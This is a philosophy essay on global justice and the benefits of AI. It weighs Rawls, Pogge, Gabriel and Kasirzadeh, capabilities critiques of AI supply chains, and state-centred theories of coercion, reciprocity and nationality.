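Pogge objects that describing sharing in the example as taking 10 a head from people in A treats closed AI as the natural arrangement and every other arrangement as interference with it. Rawls rejected the same reasoning when Robert Nozick, a libertarian critic, applied it to a single society. Without economic rules there is no distribution, so the rules do not redistribute an earlier one. One could equally say that keeping AI closed takes 6 a head from people in C. The argument applies well to AI, since a company can keep its models to itself partly because governments enforce patents, trade secrets and contracts. Anyone who agrees with Nozick that people own what they make before any government defines property will reject this argument, but they would also reject Rawls's domestic theory.

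In his 1994 article, Pogge sets the global original position aside for the sake of argument, accepts a meeting of peoples, and defends only the claim that global justice must take account of inequality between countries. Suppose each delegate thinks her people cares slightly about its standard of living as well as about just institutions. Extra income makes more difference to a poor people than to a rich one, so a delegate who does not know which she represents will prefer rules that narrow the gap, provided they do not cost too much overall. To exclude this result, Rawls has to assume that peoples have no interest at all in income beyond what just institutions require.

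Pogge proposes a global resources tax. Each people would keep control of its oil and minerals but pay a tax on what it extracted, and the tax could also cover pollution and some uses of land. Importers would bear part of the cost through higher prices. In an ideal world, the money would go to the governments of the poorest societies, according to their income per head and population. In the real world, an agency could cut off a corrupt government and work through UN bodies or charities instead. Pogge suggests capping the tax at 1 per cent of world output, about $270 billion a year at the time. A tax of $2 a barrel on oil would have raised about a sixth of that and added roughly five cents to the price of a gallon of petrol.

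The tax would not need a world government. If a country refused to pay, the others would put duties on their trade with it until they had collected what it owed. Pogge concedes that this would work only against small-scale refusal, and that the scheme needs the willing cooperation of most wealthy countries.

### Peoples that live with their choices

Rawls's main objection to a global difference principle rests on the two cases described earlier, in which one of two equally rich countries falls behind because its people prefer a slower life to industrialisation or choose to have more children.

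A cosmopolitan can accept much of what makes the industrialisation case persuasive. Rawls later suggested that his domestic theory might count leisure as a primary good, so that people who surf all day would have to support themselves. If leisure counts within a country, it can also count between countries, and the people with the slower life may not be worse off. This reply works for those who chose that life, but not for their descendants.

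In *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, Pogge draws on Rawls's domestic theory to address how far later generations should bear the consequences of earlier decisions. Under that theory, all children in a country keep their basic liberties and a fair chance of education and work, however carelessly their parents behaved. Institutions may otherwise let children bear some of the consequences of their parents' choices if the resulting incentive for parents benefits the worst-off over time. How much children should bear depends on how strongly parents respond to the incentive. A global principle could likewise make a people bear more of the consequences of its decisions than outsiders do, but not all of them.

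Pogge also doubts that a choice has fixed consequences. If parents fall into debt, their children may end up in bonded labour in a country that enforces such contracts, but the same debts do far less damage where every child can go to school whatever the parents owe. The consequences of a country's bad decision likewise depend on the international rules for lending and trade. Somebody has to decide what those rules will be before anyone can say that a people should live with the consequences of its choices.

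Rawls's cases keep some force after these replies. If richer peoples always covered the losses, a government could neglect saving and education and leave others to pay. A people that makes decisions together also has some claim to the gains and some responsibility for the losses. But the cases support limiting redistribution, not ruling it out, and they apply only to inequalities that result from a people's own choices. A country whose voters decided to spend on pensions instead of data centres resembles the people that chose a slower life, but a country does not if it lacks data centres because others refuse to sell it chips.

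### Political culture as the cause of wealth

Rawls could reply that countries choose more of their fate than this suggests, since he thinks a people's wealth depends mostly on its political culture. A cosmopolitan can answer that a girl born under a corrupt government did not create her country's political culture, any more than she would have created a shortage of rainfall. On this view, parties behind a veil that hides their nationality have to guard against a bad political culture as they would against any other undeserved circumstance.

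Rawls's explanation matters more for the choice of remedy. If bad government keeps people poor, sending money to that government may do them little good. But the difference principle favours whatever institutions would most improve the position of the worst-off, which might be honest courts or open markets rather than transfers.

Pogge also challenges the explanation by arguing that outsiders corrupt poor countries' governments. His examples include foreign powers that finance a favoured faction or support a coup, and companies that bribe officials to accept hazardous waste. For years multinational companies could deduct such bribes from their taxes at home. Pogge also criticises two international privileges that generally let whoever holds power in a country sell its resources and borrow in its name. These privileges give people a reason to attempt coups, because a general who seizes an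 oil-rich country gains an income and a line of credit that other states recognise.

Examples like these show that the global order helps shape a country's political culture, so the causes of poverty are not purely domestic. But neighbouring countries that face similar trade rules and similar foreign companies have had very different governments, as Rawls would expect. The examples do not establish how large the global order's influence is, or how much poverty a fairer order would remove.

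### Are free and equal persons a liberal idea?

Rawls objects that a global original position favours liberal societies from the start because it treats everyone as free and equal, which many decent peoples do not accept even for their own members. In the 1999 book he adds that this approach would lead liberal governments to push every other society gradually towards liberalism.

Chen answers the worry about foreign policy by separating a belief in equal rights from the use of pressure to spread it. States have joined human rights treaties by consent, and countries seeking to join the European Union accept its conditions voluntarily. This consent is not always free of pressure, since staying out can put a state at a disadvantage. But a theory can hold that all persons have equal standing without requiring governments to impose that view on others.

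Chen uses evidence from constitutions to answer the charge that the idea itself is liberal. Rawls drew his domestic principles from ideas in the public culture of democracies, so Chen looks for similar ideas in the public culture of the world. The United Nations Charter and the main human rights covenants affirm the equal rights of persons. Chen then turns to the political scientist Samuel Huntington's list of major civilisations and examines eight states where such ideas are less obviously present than in established democracies: China, Russia, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam, Thailand and Myanmar. All except Saudi Arabia have constitutions that affirm equal freedom and basic rights, and Saudi Arabia's basic law does mention the protection of human rights.

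This shows that the language of equal persons is no longer peculiar to the West, but it is weaker evidence of agreement. Article 35 of China's constitution promises freedom of speech and of the press, yet few observers would take it as a guide to how the government treats journalists. Rawls's idea of a public culture includes how courts and citizens interpret a constitution over time, which a table of articles cannot show. Still, governments that write down such promises give their citizens something to appeal to, and would find it hard to argue to other states that the idea is foreign.

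Leif Wenar and Amy Eckert, whose defence of Rawls Chen discusses, read the same public culture differently. They argue that for more than three centuries states have made the treaties and run the international organisations, and that even human rights depend on states to implement them. They conclude that it is more natural for the parties to represent peoples. Their description of international practice is accurate, but cosmopolitans want to judge that practice, and the fact that governments negotiate does not settle whose interests they should serve.

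Pogge replies that liberals who believe in the equal claims of persons should argue for global rules that reflect those claims, whether or not every people agrees. He accepts that a liberal world can leave room for non-liberal societies, but he denies that a liberal world order is itself illiberal if some peoples reject it. One neighbour can be a Catholic and the other an atheist, but their country cannot be organised both as a church and as a liberal state. Likewise, Algeria can have a religious government while another country has a secular one, but the world economy can have only one set of basic rules at a time.

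Pogge adds that toleration is a poor reason to accept inequality. When he wrote, he expected most of the world to welcome a resources tax and the rich liberal states to be its main opponents. His argument has some force for the difference principle, because many non-liberal governments of poor countries would have reason to support it. It has much less force for equal political liberties, because decent peoples would sincerely object to them and Pogge expects more conflict over them. Someone could therefore accept a global principle for income and reject one for political rights, although the original position was supposed to produce both together.

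### What people choose behind a veil

Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer's *Choosing Justice* (1992) reports experiments that simulated the veil of ignorance with groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each group discussed principles for distributing income and tried to agree unanimously on one before the experimenters randomly assigned its members to income classes and paid them accordingly. The groups could choose the highest minimum income, as the difference principle recommends, the highest average income, or the highest average with either a guaranteed minimum or a limit on the gap between rich and poor. About 78 per cent of the 81 groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, about 12 per cent chose the highest average alone, and only one group chose the highest minimum.

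In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) report five studies with 2,508 participants in total. Participants played a game in which they gathered wood from fields, some thick with trees and others nearly bare. They chose whether an AI assistant should maximise the group's total harvest or give priority to helping the worst-off players. Those who did not know which field they would have chose priority for the worst-off more often than those who knew. They also cited fairness more often when explaining their choices, and attitudes to risk did not adequately account for the difference. In a later round, when everyone knew their position, people who had first chosen without knowing it were more likely to stand by their choice.

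The studies offered people different options, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The wood-gathering game had no option with a guaranteed minimum, so people who would have liked both a floor and a high total had to choose between helping the worst-off and maximising the total. The game shows that ignorance of one's position can shift choices towards the worst-off. It does not show that people want the worst-off to have the highest possible income however much others lose, and the student groups mostly rejected that principle. In the version of the invented example where sharing reduces A's income to 80, the students' favourite principle would permit closed AI if the guaranteed minimum were 10 and require sharing if it were 15. Their principle is closer to Rawls's duty of assistance than to a global difference principle, though the students were choosing for one group, not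 for peoples.

Neither experiment can settle what the parties in an original position would choose, because Rawls defines those parties by what they know and want. The parties choose once, for life, with their liberty and livelihood at stake, whereas the participants risked a modest payment and kept their own religion, character and politics. Rawls could also reply that he is asking what people have reason to choose, and that a majority can reason badly.

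The experiments bear on some of the claims made for the original position. Rawls wants parties to choose principles they can live with once they know their place, and the later round of the wood-gathering game offers modest evidence that choosing behind a veil helps people do so. The students' choices are evidence against the claim that the difference principle is obvious to people who reason under fair conditions. But neither experiment hid anyone's nationality, and giving up some wood to a stranger in a game is very different from accepting a lower income for life because people in another country are poorer.

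## Cosmopolitan claims to the benefits of AI

Nobody yet owned the money or the wood in those experiments, but advanced AI has owners, mostly companies. A cosmopolitan can ask, without any veil of ignorance, whether the rest of the world has a claim to what these owners make. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that it does in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. Their "Central Claim" is that everyone, including people who had no direct part in developing advanced technologies, has a moral claim to benefit materially from their invention and use. Both work at Google DeepMind, and the paper appears on its website with a disclaimer that describes the views as their own. Their conclusion would impose duties on their employer, but it leaves companies much freedom over how to fulfil them, and ordinary sales can be enough if prices do not keep people out.

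The argument begins with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could make difficult births much safer, and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free. Under the Central Claim, the Chamberlens were wrong to keep the forceps secret, but inventors do not all have to do what Volvo did. They may earn more than others from their work, as long as they do not keep all the benefit.

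A material benefit is something a person actually receives, such as treatment, lessons or income, so a free AI tutor does not yet benefit any of the two billion people without internet access. The claim covers technologies that could transform many areas of life and do enormous good, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that AI might not be one of them. They offer five arguments, which they think support the claim better together than any does alone.

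### Human rights and beneficence

People need goods such as food, shelter, health care and education for a minimally decent life. No society can provide them for everyone without modern technology, so people who lack them have a claim to the technology that would help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Rawls's short list of human rights omits that right, but the argument does not depend on it, because his list includes subsistence.

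An obvious objection is that people can secure most of these goods without AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept this for many current uses, but reply that a technology can be the best feasible way to fulfil a right without being the only way. Mobile phones have helped poor countries with trade, schooling and public health, while reforming institutions can take decades. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also think rights require more as technology improves, so if AI makes much better health care normal, the minimum everyone can claim may rise. Whether AI is the best feasible way still needs evidence in each case, since a clinic without nurses may gain more from hiring some than from diagnostic software.

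On one view of human rights, the duty to fulfil them falls first on people's own states, then on richer states or whoever else has the means to help. On another, everyone has this duty directly, though each may choose how to contribute. On either view, a company with a useful diagnostic tool can acquire a duty that a health ministry has neglected. People's claim to this help ends once their rights are fulfilled.

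The argument from beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such end point and covers any benefit that technology can bring. Consequentialism, which holds that people must always bring about the best overall outcome, leads quickly to the Central Claim. Since many people reject that theory, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a weaker principle, that someone who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. The duty falls on those who develop and distribute the technology.

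But advanced AI costs a great deal to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost is small relative to the possible gains. Almost any sacrifice is small relative to a large enough gain, however, so this answer makes a seemingly modest principle nearly as demanding as consequentialism. A better answer would separate the cost of building a system from the cost of sharing it. Training a model may cost billions, while letting a rural clinic use it may cost a few cents per patient. Even then, investors who expect a company to give most of its work away may not pay for the next model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that developers need a fair return, and they leave the design of incentives to further research.

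### The luck of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think it is unfair for people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and conclude that luckier people should help reduce the difference. The resulting claims have no upper limit and grow stronger as the world becomes more unequal. Some philosophers place this duty mainly on states, while others extend it to individuals and companies.

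If the aim is fairer life chances, money might do as well as technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that access to earlier technologies such as electricity shaped what whole countries could do, and that rich states are not transferring enough money. The second reply makes technology partly a substitute for transfers that ought to happen, so the claim to technology in particular would weaken if governments made those transfers.

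It is harder to show that unfairness alone creates a duty. Simon Caney defends this claim with an example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The members of two systems of interaction know about each other but have no contact, and one system is prosperous while the other is extremely poor. A person in the prosperous system has more than a person in the poor one who has the same abilities and needs and works at least as hard. Caney sees nothing that could entitle her to the difference, so he concludes that principles of distributive justice do not depend on shared institutions.

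Kok-Chor Tan reaches a similar conclusion by asking which global order people could reasonably reject. States expect outsiders to respect their sovereignty and territory, but Tan argues that people need not accept an order that turns arbitrary facts about them into advantages for some over others.

Michael Blake's case of Atlantis is meant to show that equality has no importance in itself. In it, the world has become perfectly just by whatever standard one prefers. Atlantis then rises from the sea, and each Atlantean has a few diamonds that make her much richer than the average person elsewhere. Anyone who values equality as such must say that the Atlanteans have to share their diamonds, and that a just world became unjust merely because people discovered that others were better off. Many philosophers find this hard to believe and think that equality matters within relationships, where a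 large gap can let some people dominate or exclude others.

Comparing the two examples suggests that Caney's gets much of its force from the extreme poverty of one system. If its members lived comfortably and the others lived in luxury, fewer people would see an injustice. But if the Atlanteans arrived with a cheap cure for malaria instead of diamonds, most people would expect them to share it, even without earlier contact. AI could resemble either the diamonds or the cure, depending on its use. The Atlantis case therefore weakens comfortable people's claim to an equal share of AI wealth, but not sick people's claim to medicine that AI helps develop.

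### Shared knowledge and shared rules

Building a language model requires mathematics and science that earlier generations worked out, as well as public universities, power grids and the text that people have put online. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this stock of ideas the global tree of knowledge. They argue that developers owe something back because science is a joint practice whose members are expected to add to the common stock they use. They also argue that everyone who sustains the practice today, including miners, teachers and taxpayers, should get some return.

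Robert Nozick argued that people who passively receive a public benefit do not normally have to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies actively gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from what they build with it. This is a good reply, and it fits AI better than it fits most inventions.

It is less clear what a newborn child or a fisher on a remote island has contributed. One answer is that nobody can trace all the contributions, so benefiting everyone is the best practical way to ensure that no contributor goes without. That is a sensible policy when records are poor, but it gives little support to the claim of someone who plainly contributed nothing. Sharing the benefits in proportion to contribution would also favour countries with many engineers and universities. A claim based on contribution has no fixed cap, but it could be very small for those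 who need it most.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's remaining argument starts from the global economy, whose trade rules and sanctions shape people's lives whether or not they agree to them. Beitz's case for a global difference principle shares this premise, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not need so strong a principle. They think the present system falls short even of modest standards, since hunger affects 650 million people and stunting affects 150 million children. Everyone who takes part in an unjust system then shares the duty to correct it, and those with more power may have a larger share. The claim to AI's benefits would have a cap if justice required only a guaranteed minimum, but not if it required a global difference principle.

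Companies could object that states write the trade rules and should be the ones to repair them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that technology companies profit from the system and that responsibility extends to others who can act when states fail to. This reply supports compensation more clearly than reform, because providing free tutoring software, for example, does not make a tariff fairer.

### Whether global rules harm the poor

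Most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. Pogge builds on this belief in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), arguing that rich countries harm poor people by imposing rules that keep them poor. If he is right, even someone who recognises no strict duty to help strangers must support changing those rules.

Whether the rules harm anyone depends on what they are compared with. In the earlier invented example, people in country C had an income of 12 when AI stayed closed and 18 when others shared it. Suppose they had 10 before AI existed. The closed arrangement then leaves them 2 better off than they would be without AI, but 6 worse off than they would be if others shared it.

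Mathias Risse favours a comparison of the first sort. In *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, he argues that the global order can plausibly be credited with much of the improvement in human well-being over the last 200 years, and that it does not harm the poor. In his reply, Pogge compares how the poor fare with how anyone would fare if the global order were just. Because people disagree about justice, he uses a minimal standard, under which institutions must fulfil human rights as far as is reasonably possible. By that standard, C's people have a complaint if 12 is too little to meet basic needs and better rules could reasonably have prevented the shortfall.

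Patten argues in *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?* that this comparison leaves Pogge with two unattractive options. The first is to define a just order by fair procedures, such as trade rules that treat rich and poor countries alike. Even libertarians would struggle to deny that rigged rules do harm. But fair rules would not end poverty, because governments can neglect their poorest citizens under any trade regime, as some rich democracies do. Patten imagines that 18 million people die of poverty each year and only 2 million would die under fair rules, which would make the present rules responsible for 16 million deaths. He thinks that no such figure is credible and that only a duty to help would cover the people who remained poor.

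Alternatively, Pogge could define a just order by its results, as one in which nobody avoidably lacks essential goods. Ending harm would then end avoidable poverty by definition. But failing to help would also count as harm, and a libertarian who accepts only a duty not to harm others has not agreed to that definition.

Pogge can avoid some of this difficulty by pointing to specific rules that could feasibly be replaced. Suppose a licence forbids hospitals to adapt a medical model to a local language, although doing so would cost the model's owner nothing and make the model no more dangerous. Patients whom the model misdiagnoses as a result have a strong case that the licence harms them. By contrast, a country's lack of data centres cannot be attributed entirely to global rules, because it usually has many causes, some of them domestic.

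### Capabilities and the people who supply AI

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (Sahebi and Formosa 2025) examines how AI affects people's lives at every stage, from mining the raw materials to using a chatbot. It uses the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which measures how people are doing by what they are able to do and be. Two people with the same income can be in very different positions if one of them is ill or cannot read. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and holds that justice requires a threshold level of each for everyone. Sen objects to any fixed list because he thinks people should decide which capabilities matter through public discussion in their own context.

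Sahebi and Formosa begin with the raw materials for AI hardware. In 2024 Nvidia reported that 37 of the 237 smelters and refiners in its supply chain used minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or an adjoining country, a region where conflict and violence linked to mining have killed thousands. The supply chain also includes smelters and refiners from the Indonesian islands of Bangka and Belitung, where tin extraction has damaged farms, forests and coral reefs. These disclosures show where the minerals come from, but not the conditions at a particular mine or how much of the damage results from demand for AI. Sahebi and Formosa point out that the same minerals go into telephones and fridges, and they do not claim that AI is worse than other industries.

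Their evidence on labour is more specific to AI. Workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to make ChatGPT safer for its users. Researchers who visited three centres run by the same contractor in Kenya and Uganda found low pay, insecure contracts and harassment.

Defenders of the industry can say that a badly paid job is better than none. Sahebi and Formosa reply that most of the gains go to rich countries, that AI may later replace these workers, and that repetitive work may erode their skills. This reply does not show that the workers would have been better off without the jobs. Their case against the terms of the work is stronger, because companies could pay more and provide mental health care while still offering the jobs.

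Sahebi and Formosa cite a 2017 forecast by the accounting firm PwC that AI could raise world output by 14 per cent by 2030, with the greatest gains in North America and China. They also cite tests in which ChatGPT performed worse in languages with little online text. Those tests are weak evidence about the size of the gap today, because they date from 2023 and models have changed a great deal since. The lack of reliable electricity and internet access in many poor countries is harder to fix with a better model than the language gap is.

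Sahebi and Formosa conclude that AI puts "downward pressure" on the capabilities of people who may already be near or below the threshold. They acknowledge that some of these people will gain from AI and that thresholds are hard to set. Their evidence does not measure AI's overall effect, but it shows real harms and is enough to support remedies aimed at them. They propose, among other things, fair wages and safe conditions for supply-chain workers, pre-release assessments of how a system will affect people's capabilities, and investment in neglected languages.

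### Who has a claim

The five arguments lead to different conclusions when applied to three invented people who own no part of any AI company. The table assumes that the developers lose little by sharing.

| Argument | Farmer in a very poor country who lacks basic health care | Teacher in a middle-income country whose rights are fulfilled | Engineer in a rich country without AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
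| Human rights | Yes | No | No |
| Beneficence | Yes | Yes | Yes, but she probably gains least |
| Luck of birth | Yes | Yes, against people in richer countries | No |
| Tree of knowledge | Yes, but her contribution is hard to trace | Yes | Yes, perhaps the largest |
| Global economic institutions | Yes, if the rules are unjust to her | Only if the rules are unjust to her | Probably not |

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say the argument from birth applies to everyone, but it gives lucky people duties more than claims. The engineer therefore has to rely on beneficence and the tree of knowledge. The farmer can appeal to all five arguments, so a critic who rejects two or three of them has not answered her. Together, the arguments support priority for people who are badly off better than they support a claim that everyone holds equally.

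### Benefit without possession

The Central Claim is a claim to the benefits of a technology, which does not include a right to possess the technology itself. Similarly, a cancer patient may have a right to radiotherapy, but she has no right to keep the radioactive source at home or to write the hospital's safety rules. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish the claim from a right to say how people govern a technology, though they think such a right probably exists too. They add that when a technology can do great harm as well as good, restrictions on sharing knowledge may be necessary, and developers can provide tools or services instead.

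Under an AI agreement, then, a country's citizens can have a claim to better medicine or schooling even if their government has no claim to download the most capable models. A crop-disease service that runs on a phone could satisfy part of that claim, as could money from a tax on AI profits. A country that has a model but lacks the computers to run it has received no material benefit.

A service is easier to withdraw than a downloaded model, so developers who offer only a service must make it dependable to satisfy the cosmopolitan claim to AI's benefits. A government that wants to withhold a model for safety reasons should therefore be able to say what people abroad will get instead and how long they can rely on it.

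Some governments would use powerful AI to persecute their own citizens. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think human rights require limits on such uses, including surveillance. But citizens do not lose their claims to the benefits of AI because of what their government might do. If selling a general-purpose model to the government is too dangerous, others could supply medicines or support a translation service that the government does not control.

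### When safety rules delay benefits

Safety restrictions can also cause deaths, often among people who have gained least from AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that sharing arrangements should be sensitive to risk, but they do not explain how to weigh a delay against a danger.

A hypothetical new AI system would prevent 20,000 deaths a year in country C, which has a twentieth of the world's population. If it is released now, there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will misuse it and kill 10 million people, spread evenly across the world. A year of further work would remove the danger. Releasing the system now would prevent 20,000 deaths but cause 100,000 expected deaths (1 per cent of 10 million), so waiting would save 80,000 lives in expectation. If the chance of disaster were below 0.2 per cent, waiting would lead to more expected deaths than releasing the system now.

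With a 1 per cent risk, delay is best for the world but bad for C. It prevents 5,000 expected deaths in C and 95,000 elsewhere, but all 20,000 people who die because of the delay live in C.

Beneficence supports the delay because it concerns the total benefit. Under the argument from birth, C's people have a special complaint, because they are already worse off through bad luck and now also bear the burden of everyone else's safety. Under the human rights argument, people on both sides have a right to life. A cosmopolitan can satisfy all three by accepting the delay and requiring those who gain from it to prevent as many deaths in C as earlier release would have prevented, through other means such as clinics and vaccines. If they refuse, releasing the system may still be wrong, but C's people have an unmet claim.

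This reasoning favours restrictions proportionate to the danger. A tool that reads chest X-rays should not be delayed because a general model could help someone design a pathogen. The MIRI draft partly follows this principle by leaving drug discovery research unrestricted and letting people use existing models. How much the poorest would lose from a halt therefore depends on what new general models could do for them that other tools could not, which nobody knows.

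The poorest would also lose less from a halt if the benefits were never going to reach them. A company that opposes a safety rule on behalf of poor patients should be able to show how it would get the treatment to them. Without such a plan, its argument mostly concerns customers who can pay. Governments that restrict exports in the name of poor countries' safety should likewise be able to show how the restrictions would protect those countries, since they bear some of the risk of systems built elsewhere. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention, without developing the point, that people exposed to such risks may be owed compensation.

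Claims to the benefits of AI give less guidance on checking compliance and on voting. For a cosmopolitan, sovereignty alone does not justify refusing inspectors when a project endangers people elsewhere, but this does not settle who should send them. If Sahebi and Formosa are right about the supply chain, inspectors might have to visit mines and labelling offices as well as data centres. The Central Claim does not require giving people a vote, since a company could satisfy it by providing everyone with excellent free health care and schooling without consulting them.

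## State-centred views: coercion, reciprocity and nationality

State-centred writers hold that anyone in desperate need has a claim to help from people anywhere, but that people have to justify being richer than others only to those with whom they share a state. They give great weight to the fact that a state makes and enforces laws. A company that gave the whole world free health care and schooling would still make no laws for the people it served, and anyone who disliked the service could stop using it without police intervening.

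State-centred theorists disagree about which feature of a state gives rise to special duties of justice. Michael Blake points to its use of force, Thomas Nagel to its making law in its citizens' name, Andrea Sangiovanni to the goods that citizens provide for one another, and David Miller to nationality. This matters for AI because an international authority strong enough to inspect data centres and license training might acquire some of these features, and therefore duties that its founders did not intend.

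State-centred theorists also disagree about what people owe foreigners. On the strong form of the view, people owe foreigners only humanitarian help and respect for basic rights. On the moderate form, they also have some weaker duties of justice, chiefly to help each state function. In *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, Cohen and Sabel (2006) draw a similar line between strong and weak statism and attribute the strong form to Nagel. Blake, Sangiovanni and Miller hold the moderate form.

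### Coercion that needs a justification

Blake's *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001) starts from autonomy, a person's ability to form a plan for her life and follow it. In *Global Justice and the Role of the State*, Ronzoni and Valentini find two grounds of justice in his argument. The first is humanity. Everybody needs certain resources and freedoms to be autonomous, so everybody has a claim to enough of them, but not to an equal share. The second is coercion by a state. People cannot be autonomous without the rule of law, secure food, basic health care and education, and Blake thinks only a coercive state can provide these. But by forcing people to obey, the state also threatens the autonomy it makes possible.

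Blake answers that a state may coerce people if they could reasonably accept its rules. According to Ronzoni and Valentini, this means everyone must have equal access to basic freedoms and economic goods, and equal control over the institutions. If the police evict a tenant, for example, she can ask why the law treats the building as her landlord's. Her share of wealth depends on property and tax rules that the state enforces against her, and she has a complaint if other rules would have left people like her with more. A foreigner cannot ask that state the same question, because it does not enforce its property law on her. Blake therefore thinks people have no complaint of justice merely because others abroad are richer, but they do have one if they are too poor to live autonomously.

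The step from coercion to equality is open to doubt. The state could answer the tenant that its laws protect her and that she has a vote and enough to live on. Blake has to show that she could still reasonably object to the degree of inequality, and a reader who finds Rawls's difference principle too demanding within a state may not agree.

### Law made in its subjects' name

The best-known defence of the strong form comes from Nagel in *El problema de la justicia global* (2015), the Spanish translation of an essay he published in 2005. He accepts Thomas Hobbes's view that justice needs a sovereign, because just institutions depend on large numbers of people following the same rules, and even well-meaning people cannot count on one another to do so unless somebody enforces them. Nagel's "political conception" gives no reason to regret that the world has no sovereign, although a cosmopolitan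 who shared Hobbes's view could regret it. He compares duties of justice to those of marriage and parenthood, which bind spouses and parents although nobody has a duty to marry or have children.

In Nagel's view, duties of distributive justice depend on the state acting in its citizens' name as well as coercing them. Citizens must obey the law but are also its supposed authors, and the state expects them to accept its authority even when they disagree with a decision. Because it asks for their active cooperation, it owes them a reason to accept the inequalities its laws produce. Nagel admits that being born into a particular state is as arbitrary as being born into a particular family, but he claims that arbitrary inequalities need a special justification only among people who share responsibility for the system that produces them.

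He uses immigration to show the difference. A country's entry rules can change the lives of people abroad as much as its tax laws change the lives of its citizens. But the country does not make those rules in foreigners' names or ask foreigners to uphold them, so it does not owe their interests equal consideration. It must still respect their human rights, which is why it must sometimes admit refugees. A state has a right to be left alone only if it does not harm others.

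For Nagel, humanitarian duties depend on how badly off people are in absolute terms, while justice concerns how they fare compared with one another. If the poorest countries reached a decent minimum, his view would require no further redistribution between countries. He concedes that this view is convenient for people in rich countries, but says that does not make it false. He finds it hard to choose between the cosmopolitan and political conceptions of justice, and claims only that the political one is probably right.

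Nagel considers a compromise in which duties of justice weaken as institutional ties do. He compares the Californian who picks his lettuce with the Filipino who assembles his computer. Both work under rules that also bind him, but he shares far fewer rules with the Filipino, so perhaps he owes her a weaker form of equality. Nagel doubts this because trade agreements are bargains between governments, and he does not see why a bargain that nobody made in her name should give her any claim to equal treatment.

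### Reciprocity among citizens

Sangiovanni, in *Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State* (2007), imagines a state that loses its means of enforcing its laws in a terrorist attack, but whose citizens go on obeying and paying taxes because they think they should. If duties of equality depend on coercion, they lapse when the state loses its means of enforcement and return when it regains them. Few people would accept this. Blake could reply that the law still claims a right to coerce, but then the claim to authority matters more than the force, which brings his view closer to Nagel's.

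In Sangiovanni's account, people who obey the law, pay taxes and take part in public life provide one another with goods that everyone needs, such as protection from attack and a stable system of property and markets. A surgeon earns a high income because millions of others keep up the system that rewards her skill, and she owes them a fair return. Foreigners do not provide these goods in the same way. Sangiovanni thinks international organisations lack the courts, taxes and police to do so and have to rely on states.

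This last claim is about facts, which may be changing. Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, develops the view towards egalitarian duties between countries. One argument for such duties is that a state may import the fuel for its power stations and the chips in its tax office, so its basic services depend on people abroad. Sangiovanni could answer that the state has paid for the fuel and chips, while nobody pays citizens to obey the law. This reply repeats Barry's point about trade, and it works only if the price was fair.

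Reciprocity is also a poor basis for the claims of people who cannot contribute, such as those with severe disabilities. Its defenders have to say that society supports them for some other reason, and then explain why that reason does not also apply to people in other countries.

### Nationality and collective responsibility

Miller starts from nations, which need not coincide with states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and other nationalists share the modest conclusion that nationality has some moral weight, so principles of distribution that are right within a nation may be wrong for the world.

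One of Miller's arguments concerns what equality across nations would mean. Suppose one village has a school but no church and another has a church but no school. Members of a single nation may agree on which village is better off because they share an understanding of what schools and churches are for, but people from different nations may not. Equalising access to AI would raise the same problem if one country had excellent translation software and another had excellent medical software. The problem is less serious at the extremes, since a country with neither is clearly worse off than a country with both, and Miller supports a global minimum of basic rights.

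Miller also argues, in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), that nations are responsible for much of what they do. He imagines an employee-controlled firm where the majority votes to keep using a process that pollutes a river. The minority have to help pay for the clean-up, because they share the firm's profits and had a fair say in the decision. He thinks citizens can be responsible for their nation's policies in a similar way.

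Applied to AI, this would make the citizens of a country that hosts a reckless developer share the cost of any damage it causes abroad, including those who voted for stricter rules. The case is strongest if voters chose weak regulation and the industry's taxes paid for their schools. It is much weaker if a few executives made the decisions in secret.

The nationality view has difficulty explaining duties within states such as Belgium and Canada, which contain more than one national community. Few people think that citizens of these states owe less to compatriots who speak another language. If solidarity were the basis of the duty, a majority that despised a minority would also owe it less. Miller can reply that living under common institutions gradually makes people into a nation, but that gives the institutions much of the moral importance.

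### Rules without a real exit

Cohen and Sabel think an international body can be more than a mere bargain without being a state. In their view, a body such as the World Trade Organization, which most states cannot realistically leave, owes people more than humanitarian concern. It must include them, which means giving their interests due weight when it makes rules and justifying its decisions with reasons they could accept. They treat inclusion as a requirement of justice, though a less demanding one than the difference principle.

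Nagel anticipates the point about exit and holds that even a very strong incentive to join does not turn a voluntary association into a coercive authority. International bodies also act for states, which answer to their own citizens. On the Basel Committee, for instance, central bank officials agree on banking standards, which each central bank then applies under its own state's authority. The committee's members do not answer to the combined population of the countries involved.

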